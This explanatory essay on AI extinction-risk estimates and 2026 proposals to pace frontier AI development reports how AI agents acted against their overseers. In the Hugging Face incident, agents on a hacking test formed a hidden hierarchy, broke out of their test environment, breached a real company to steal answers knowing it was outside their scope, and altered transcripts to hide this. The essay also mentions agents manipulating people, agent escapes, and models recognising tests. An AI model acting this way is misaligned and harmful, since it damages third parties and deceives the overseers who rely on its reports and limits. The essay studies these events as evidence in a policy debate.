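The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. The debate was only part of the reason, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. At the end, the concerned group's median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

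The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But they disagreed about the consequences. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

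The groups were much closer over a longer period. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. Severe harm included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon a disaster could happen and whether it would be as bad as extinction.

The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The expected effect of learning the answer was to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Years of further evidence may therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

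Both groups also found it informative whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because people expect trusted peers to respond to new information, not because they want to fit in. Either way, members of a group don't reach their conclusions separately, which is another reason not to treat each warning as independent evidence.

The project had only 22 participants, none chosen at random, so it can't show which view is more common. But it makes either side harder to dismiss as uninformed. A reader who trusts Hubinger because he has thought hard about the question would need to explain why people with good forecasting records still estimated about 0.1% after spending 80 hours on it.

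### Why some researchers are not convinced

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found AMI Labs. He has had the inside view that is supposed to worry people, yet he remains unconvinced. He has given three main reasons over the years.

LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. In his view, people compete for dominance because they evolved as a social species, and engineers have no need to build that drive into a machine. The usual reply is that an AI might seek power without such a drive, because acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, even a harmless one.

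LeCun also thinks that language models are a poor route to human-level AI, because they learn mainly from text and have little grasp of the physical world or ability to plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weaken this argument somewhat, because they ran on language models and could evidently plan. LeCun's own company is developing an alternative to language models, so he too has a commercial interest in his view.

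His third reason is that engineers will make AI safe as they build it, much as they made jet engines reliable through years of design and testing. Most technologies became safe this way, and the argument is strong if AI improves gradually and its early failures are small. It is weaker if recursive self-improvement leaves little time between a system that can do limited damage and one that nobody can stop.

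The sceptics in the 2023 debate started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Some thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe damage, or that many tasks would still require people for a long time. The sceptics also tended to think that killing every human would be difficult even for an advanced AI, and that society would respond to the danger. The concerned group replied that less intelligent species, such as large mammals, have often died out after a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived.

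The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The attack on Hugging Face was arguably such a demonstration, although it didn't show that an AI could survive for long against people trying to shut it down. Many of the sceptics were also quite worried about AI. One thought that even a 1% risk was high, and another thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance.

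### METR's check on a reassuring claim

Insiders also make judgements that sound reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It covered models that existed on 15 July, including Model 2. Readers may reasonably wonder how this fits with a warning from the company's head of alignment science.

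Much of the report's argument rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at deceiving the people who oversee them. If they can't hide bad behaviour, and Anthropic hasn't seen severe misalignment, that is good evidence that there is none. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but finds the evidence for it weak, since it comes largely from tests, which a deceptive model might recognise.

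In METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

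The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed passages, but did neither. METR had much greater access to company data for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

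Gyges doubts that METR can hold Anthropic to account, because METR is small, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and has staff with social ties to the industry. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Those ties are a reason to give METR less weight when it agrees with Anthropic, but they make its criticisms more credible, since evaluators who wanted to please the company would not have criticized its monitoring.

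The low rating is compatible with Hubinger's estimate because the two concern different systems. Anthropic assessed the models it had in July. Hubinger also considers the risk from current models low, but he was thinking mainly of a superintelligence that somebody might build by 2036.

Anthropic's own assessments have become less reassuring as its models have improved. In an earlier risk report, on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also admitted to errors in training, monitoring and security, and said that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models. By August the rating for misalignment had risen to low, mainly because the company had become less certain of its argument. If METR is right that the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, then as those abilities improve, the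 rating will hold only if alignment and monitoring improve too.

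## What the July letter and the September essay asked for

In July 2026, more than a thousand people at frontier AI companies signed a letter about their fear that capabilities would soon outpace the means of controlling them. Amodei signed it too, and in September he went further and called for slowing AI down in his own essay. The letter did not call for a slowdown, though press reports tended to present both texts as doing so.

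AI companies had discussed slowing down before either text appeared. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, leaders of AI companies said that everyone would probably be better off if they slowed down, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. In June, Anthropic urged AI companies, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* covered the proposal and the doubts about it.

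### The wording of the July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It says nobody can predict exactly how much this would speed up progress, but warns of a real risk that capabilities will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It therefore argues that industry, government and society may "need the option to buy time". It adds that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing the whole frontier together.

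The signatories then made one request, that the US government support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

The signatories asked for preparation and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They set no date for a slowdown, no limit on the pace of progress and no test for deciding when to use the tools. They also didn't specify the tools, which would presumably have to include ways of measuring progress and checking what rivals are doing. Taken literally, the request covers only automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, and not AI progress in general.

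Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*, correctly states that the signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time. But the full headline refers to "an AI slowdown plan", and a plan would have to specify when to slow down and by how much. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* also explains that the signatories wanted the option to exist later, but adds that many of the same firms "want brakes". The signatories were employees, and most of their employers had taken no position. The exceptions were OpenAI and Anthropic, which both posted messages of support from their official accounts, according to the policy researchers Fist and Khan on the blog Noahpinion.

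Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that he had talked to many of the signatories and that "they don't want a pause". That may be true of most of them, but their published comments vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about it and knows that the others do too. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. When the list stood at 1,171 names, only 76 people had added a comment, too few to tell how many would have signed a stronger letter.

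### Who signed

The letter appeared on 28 July with 1,134 signatories. It had more than 1,200 by the next day and more than 1,300 by early August, from every American frontier AI company, according to Fist and Khan. Most had signed by the first day, so the letter had probably circulated inside the companies before publication.

Anthropic's 533 signatories made up 47% of the first-day total. OpenAI's staff accounted for 29%, Google's for 17% and Meta's for 5%. Google is a far larger employer than Anthropic, so support was evidently much more common at Anthropic. The senior signatories were spread more evenly:

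- **Anthropic:** Amodei; Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer; and Jack Clark, another co-founder
- **OpenAI:** Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, and Mark Chen, chief research officer
- **Google:** Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and Anca Dragan, a vice president responsible for AI safety and alignment
- **Meta:** Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of its AI division, and Dawn Song, a vice president for AI research.

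Several of these people direct the research the letter is about, so they would have to carry out any slowdown. They also know better than almost anyone how close their companies are to automating that research. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, found it "striking" that so many people at rival companies agreed. But the request was fairly easy to agree on, because it was addressed to the government and required nothing of the signatories.

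The signatures did not commit the companies to anything. Seven weeks after Meta's chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distanced the company from a coordinated slowdown. He wrote that every company already had good reason to go no faster than safety allowed, and could ensure this on its own. The Next Web reports that shortly before the July letter, Meta had also joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If the most advanced models were open-weight, it would be hard to control the pace of frontier development, since developers anywhere could keep building on them.

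### The attack on Hugging Face

A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. The letter did not mention the attack, which Nolan reports had caused widespread alarm inside and outside the companies. Much of what later made the attack notorious became public only in August, after most of the signatories had added their names.

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on an extremely difficult test of how well its models could hack. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but investigators later found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a shared message board. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy in which some assigned jobs to others. About 700 joined an attack in which they got out of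 the test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole the answers to the test.

The agents often recognised that hacking a real company was not part of their assignment. One noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", but reasoned that the task was impossible and that other agents were already attacking the company. Another did not delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had gained. Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some agents also hid evidence of how they had obtained the answers, altering parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined.

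The damage was small. Hugging Face detected and contained the break-in on its own and reported it to the police days before OpenAI linked it to its testing. In *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, Alspach (2026) quotes OpenAI calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI but found it "mind-blowing" that the models had done all this autonomously.

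OpenAI investigated the attack, as did an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems. The outside team had six days and covered only a narrow slice of it. There was so much data that the team relied on AI agents to read it, and the agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes. The figures above are therefore probably less exact than they look, and the account may be incomplete.

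Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last one people get. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, puts more emphasis on OpenAI's supervision. For months, the company had trained models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it noticed only after the attack.

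The two readings suggest different remedies. If the main problem was poor supervision, OpenAI could fix much of it with better monitoring and a more secure test environment, and other companies might not need to slow down. If the main problem was the agents' willingness to break rules they recognised, those measures would not fix it. The messages support the second reading fairly strongly, because the agents had understood the limits of their task and ignored them. But the agents were pursuing a high score on a test, which is quite different from trying to take power from people, so anyone who treats the attack as a preview of a catastrophe is extrapolating.

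### Amodei's two reasons

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei did extrapolate from the attack, and gave it as one of his two reasons for a slowdown. The other was AI's growing role in building its own successors. The July signatories had thought this might soon get out of control. Six and a half weeks later, Amodei thought it was already speeding up progress considerably.

The reasons depend on each other. A swarm of misaligned agents did little harm in July because it was not very capable. If capabilities grow slowly, developers have time to find out why the agents misbehaved and fix the cause before a similar swarm becomes dangerous. They have less time as AI gets faster at improving AI.

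Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely, and a persistent one is hard to remove. He thought it might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the potential damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

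That puts the danger between March and September 2027. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the forecast as a warning that rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months", which leaves out the later end of the range. Amodei called it "my worry" and gave no probability. He was also describing what such a swarm would be able to do. An actual takeover would still require someone to run similarly misaligned agents and fail to contain them, so he may have been right about capabilities even if no botnet has appeared by September 2027. Evaluators could test the forecast about capabilities more directly by releasing agents on a simulated network.

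Damage on this scale would meet the MIT FutureTech panel's $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe but fall far short of extinction. Amodei's most specific argument for slowing down therefore doesn't depend on the extinction risk estimates widely reported that week, and someone who finds Hubinger's 10% estimate absurd could still accept it.

Amodei rejected the idea that the attack showed only one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every frontier AI company to act as if the attack had happened to it. He also thought slowing down would have real downsides. He expected AI to be able to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

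### The three steps

Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and proposed three steps for doing so. Companies and governments would not have to take them strictly in order.

The first step is for each frontier AI company to give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and promises, report incidents and help assess alignment. They would examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did, and called on governments to require it of the other companies.

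In the second step, frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult and need government support. The word "unchecked" could mean that companies must slow down, or that they may move at any speed as long as someone is checking their progress.

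The third step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the levels of agreement that Amodei had in mind, from the easiest to the hardest:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons
- tests of models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body
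- a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. In his view, a country that slowed from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might gain a great deal of safety.

Anthropic's one commitment did not require it to slow down. The company could give evaluators desks and laptops and keep training models as fast as before. Amodei argued that this step should come first because nobody will trust a promise to slow down unless outsiders can verify it. That makes sense, but evaluators can't verify a speed limit until one exists, and he left the limits to the second and third steps, which Anthropic can't carry out alone.

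He also didn't say how much slower AI should advance, except that progress would "still seem fast". But he said American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. If that lead were nine months, for example, the democracies could slow down without China by a total of no more than nine months.

Anthropic made more specific political demands the same day. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called on the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. She also called for a national law requiring companies to test frontier models and allowing the government to block unsafe ones.

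### What Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed

Musk replied first, about an hour after the essay appeared. He quoted it on X and added, "Dario is right." He didn't specify whether he meant the danger, the need to slow down or all three steps. A few months earlier he had told the Economist that the heads of the leading companies should meet to discuss safety and test one another's models. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as doubting that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. He thought competitors could find problems in a week or two and would have an incentive to keep each other honest. Amodei, by contrast, wanted independent evaluators backed by governments. These reports don't mention any promise by Musk to admit evaluators to SpaceXAI. Anthropic was also a major customer for his data centres.

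Altman's endorsement went further. At 12:30 p.m. he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but thought OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law.

OpenAI had already been moving in this direction. Six days before the essay, Pachocki wrote that "racing forward at all costs" seemed absurd to anyone who understood how serious the stakes were, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports. That same week, Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, promised to advocate international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Altman said in an interview the day before the essay that OpenAI would not go public in 2026,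 though the news came out on the same day as the essay.

Altman also wrote that pacing meant AI progress would remain rapid, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety cases and monitoring have significant costs. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) By this definition, a company paces itself whenever its safety work slows it down. Outsiders would find that hard to check, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have gone without that work. OpenAI could release models more quickly in 2027 than in 2026 and still truthfully say that it was pacing.

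Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, was the last of the three to respond, at 7 p.m. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through, but the direction is correct". He thus endorsed the aim without committing himself to any particular step. Earlier in the year he had proposed a different institution, a standards body that would develop tests for AI models in areas relevant to national security. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry regulates its own firms, and expected AI companies would probably have to fund it.

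The only firm promises were Anthropic's and OpenAI's to let evaluators in, though Berkowitz concluded the next day that "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves". Amodei wanted global coordination, but as the last and most difficult part of his plan. Neither Musk, in his three words, nor Altman, in his sentence about pacing the frontier, mentioned other countries. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, nevertheless describes three chief executives as calling for a "global slowdown".

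The table compares what each person or group asked for or promised.

| Text | Request or promise | Addressee | When it applies | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | US government | Build the tools now, use them if progress outruns control | None |
| Essay, step one | Admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic; other frontier AI companies; governments, which should require it | Now | Public promise by Anthropic, request to everyone else |
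| Essay, step two | Common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | Frontier AI companies in democracies, with government support | Now | None |
| Essay, step three | Agreements with authoritarian states, up to a speed limit | US and other democratic governments | Now, as far as possible | None |
| Musk's post | Agreement with Amodei | Nobody in particular | Not stated | None |
| Altman's posts | Slower progress, embedded evaluators and federal safety standards | OpenAI and the US government | Now | Public promise on evaluators only |
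| Hassabis's post | Agreement with the direction of the essay | Nobody in particular | Not stated | None |

The two companies' public promises were not legally binding, and Anthropic had already withdrawn its earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own.

### Objections to the messenger

Some critics objected mainly to who was asking. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of arguing for ending open-source AI and concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, having beaten OpenAI and made a profit for two quarters in a row.

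A leading company has something to gain from a slowdown that freezes everyone's position. But Amodei's plan would let outside assessors see inside Anthropic and let governments set some of the rules, which a company trying only to protect its lead might prefer to avoid. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, liked the idea of embedded evaluators and welcomed "deliberate pacing", but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the process and that academics and other countries should have a say.

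David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, instead dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to the companies' advantage. OpenAI could reply that it had said in August that it would slow the development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators did not meet the challenge. But a refusal to slow down wouldn't prove that a company was cynical, because one that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might still refuse to go first if it expected less careful rivals to overtake it.

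## Whether extra time would reduce the risk

Whoever goes first, a slowdown makes people safer only if somebody uses the extra time to make AI safer. Otherwise it postpones the danger and the benefits together. The argument for slowing down has three premises:

- The risk depends on the gap between what AI models can do and how well developers can align and control them.
- Researchers need time with capable models to close that gap.
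- Companies would use the time they gained to close it.

A person could accept all three and still oppose a slowdown because the delay would cost too much.

### Whether safety work is keeping up

Misaligned agents become more dangerous as they become more capable, as the July swarm illustrated, and some evidence suggests that safety work is falling behind. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, date the first escapes of agents inside OpenAI to May, roughly two months before the company disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. They also mention an incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people. The two-month delay is a bad sign, even though Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted disaster long before these events and so had reason to pick out the alarming ones.

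Christiano is less firmly pessimistic. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he cited the "continued difficulty of alignment" and wrote that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He also noted OpenAI's prediction that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. His own guess was several months to several years.

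According to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects that developers can stop models from exploiting flaws in their tests and can build better graders, which should help for the next few generations of models. But Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves while rapidly improving one another.

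Safety work may therefore be adequate for existing models and still fail for later ones. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, even though he thinks Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. METR found that the July models were low-risk mainly because of their limited abilities, which also suggests that more capable models could be riskier. These are expert judgements, because nobody can measure capability and safety on a common scale, but these experts agree that the gap between the two is likely to widen as models improve.

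### Why Amodei changed his mind about timing

Amodei dismisses the idea of a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents, let alone deceive, cheat or hack to any significant degree. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment.

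This argument is convincing for some research, since nobody could have studied how 1,200 agents form a hierarchy when no model could run as an agent for long. It is less convincing for other preparation, because a government doesn't need a deceptive model to train inspectors or pass a law on reporting incidents, and it could have used six months in 2023 for that. Amodei himself counts more time for public debate among the benefits of slowing down now.

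The same reasoning could justify waiting longer before slowing down. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system that is ready to become superintelligent, because they could study the actual system and use it to speed up their safety research. They would solve the easiest problems first, so safety progress would soon slow again.

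In one of Bostrom's scenarios, which uses invented numbers, safety work reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for one year and 5% a year for the next five. If the risk started at 20%, it would fall to about 10.5% in the first 16 months and only to about 8% over the following five years. Under these assumptions, a short pause when safety work is reducing risk fastest achieves more than a long one at any other time.

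The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against SURA*. He argues that if nobody can arrange a global pause, companies that take alignment seriously should save whatever lead they have and use it to study models on the brink of superintelligence. He calls this a dangerous plan with many subtle points to get right. One difficulty is recognising when models are on the brink. According to Patel, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. If progress is that fast, a company waiting for the ideal moment could easily miss it.

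### How much time a slowdown would buy

A delay in AI development may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the delay. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project modeled a six-week postponement of one pretraining run while other research continued. In their model, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Most of the progress still happens because researchers can keep improving algorithms and running experiments during the delay.

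The team expects more from a waiting period, a required delay before a new model may help build its successor. It estimates that if companies waited 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027, full automation of AI research would come about two months later than it otherwise would, and AI that can do nearly all office work would come three and a half to five months later. These are medians of very wide ranges. The delays are much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for, although he wants a government agency to be able to lengthen the waiting period substantially.

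For extra time to reduce the risk, companies also have to spend it on safety. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving describes a pause in which a company stops capability research and moves the staff to alignment and products. The pause would give alignment more staff as well as more time. The staff moved to products would keep the company in business but wouldn't make a future superintelligence any safer.

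Christiano wants companies to use the extra time to improve security, pausing algorithmic progress until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American developers could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. Outsiders could also check improvements in security much more easily than improvements in alignment.

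### What a year's delay would have to achieve

People would keep dying during a delay, even if the time were used well. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI, if it didn't kill everybody, would immediately end all such deaths. Delaying it by a year would then result in the deaths of 0.75% of living people. If the delay also cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, it would save an expected 1% of them, which is more than would die because of it. The break-even point is a cut of about 0.75 percentage points.

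Whether a year could achieve this depends partly on how large the risk is. Safety researchers would have to remove less than a tenth of a 10% risk, but three-quarters of a 1% risk. The median sceptic in the 2023 debate ended with an estimate of 0.12%. If the risk is that low, a year's delay would not be worthwhile on this calculation even if it eliminated the risk.

Delaying AI can cause just as many deaths even if its benefits arrive slowly. If cures took 20 years to reach people after advanced AI arrived, a year's delay would push them from year 20 to year 21, and a year's worth of deaths would still follow. A delay would cause fewer deaths if AI can prevent only some deaths, or if something other than AI is holding up the cures. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, for instance, getting the AI a year later might postpone a cure by only three months.

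Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. A short delay barely affects those people, because they would be born after the cures arrived either way. Counting them makes waiting look much better, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths at once, and only people now alive count | 0.75 points |
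| AI ends half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| A year's delay in AI postpones the cures by three months | 0.19 points |
| Future people count equally, and there would be ten times as many of them as people now alive | 0.07 points |

Counting more future people would lower the last figure further, but not to zero, because humanity might die out during the wait in some other way that a well-aligned superintelligence would have prevented. If that risk is 0.1% a year, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile, however many future people are counted.

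All these thresholds are small compared with the reduction Amodei hopes for. If the risk is 10% and two extra years halve it, the risk falls by 5 percentage points. That is more than three times the 1.5 points needed to justify a two-year delay under the table's least favourable assumption. But the result depends most on how quickly safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

### Bostrom's surgery patient

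Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient might die during surgery but will certainly die without treatment, and has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because people who refuse to play Russian roulette are safe.

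His simplest model considers only people now alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise that average to about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

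These high limits apply to a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, whereas supporters of pacing want to launch it later. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait if safety work reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The table gives some of his results.

| Risk at the start | Best wait if the risk falls by 10% a year | Best wait if it falls by 50% a year |
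|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

If safety work is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long. People would need to wait longest between these extremes, when the risk is high and falls steadily but slowly.

The results depend heavily on the assumed death rate. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, to match an average of 40 remaining years of life. The true share is less than a third of that because the world's population is young. With a constant death rate of 0.75%, his equations would lengthen the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years. The best estimate lies between those two waits, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they grow older. For a delay of only a year or two, the lower death rate is much closer to the actual rate.

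Bostrom also considers developers who can test a system and learn how dangerous it is. They do best by launching soon if the tests go well and waiting if they don't, rather than fixing a launch date in advance. This works only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

People would also disagree about how long to wait. An 85-year-old with cancer has much less to lose from an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, and is much less likely to survive a delay. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst-off, who include many old and sick people, would make the optimal delay shorter.

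He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards highly capable AI, then being ready to pause briefly before using it at full scale. Whether this supports Amodei's call depends on how close the models of 2026 are to that level of capability. If they are nearly there, he and Amodei want much the same thing.

Häggström describes the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, and finds that position abhorrent. But Bostrom deliberately left future generations out of the analysis and warned that they and other factors could change the conclusion. He had argued in a 2003 paper that if future people count, even very long delays could be worthwhile for a small reduction in existential risk.

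### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studied a different benefit, economic growth. In his first model, each year of running AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% risk of extinction. People can run the AI for as long as they like, then switch it off and keep the gains.

Jones starts with the value Americans place on a year of life, about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people grow richer, because another car matters less to someone who already has three, and that person would lose more by dying. With these growth and risk figures, it is best to switch the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

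How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can keep rising without limit. If γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink much faster, and even infinite wealth would add only a limited amount of well-being.

| Value of γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
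|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% higher | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% higher | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the best choice in all three cases is not to use the AI at all. A government that can't tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk therefore can't use the model to decide whether to run AI for decades or switch it off today. Jones made up both percentages to illustrate the trade-off.

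In a second model, the risk comes all at once when people adopt AI. With γ at 2, a society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% growth. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the limit would rise only to 7.1%. Longer lives raise the limit much more, because extra years don't lose their value in this model the way extra money does. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived to 200 on average instead of 100, the limit would be 29%.

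If AI only makes people richer, putting more weight on the future lowers the limit in the infinite-wealth case from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. But if AI also halves the death rate, more weight on the future raises the limit from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer.

That 91% has little bearing on a temporary slowdown. Jones compares adopting AI with never adopting it, which would deprive all later generations of longer lives, while a one-year wait would deprive them of almost nothing. He mentions delaying AI until safety work has reduced the risk, but his model doesn't include that option. He also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people consider extinction much worse, so they should accept less risk than his figures suggest.

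### Losing the benefits for good

A slowdown would do far more harm if it became permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress in the short run depends on massive investment, which could disappear if companies paused. The result would be an "AI winter", a long period with little funding, after which progress would depend mainly on gradual improvements in chips. In wolajacy's view, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk.

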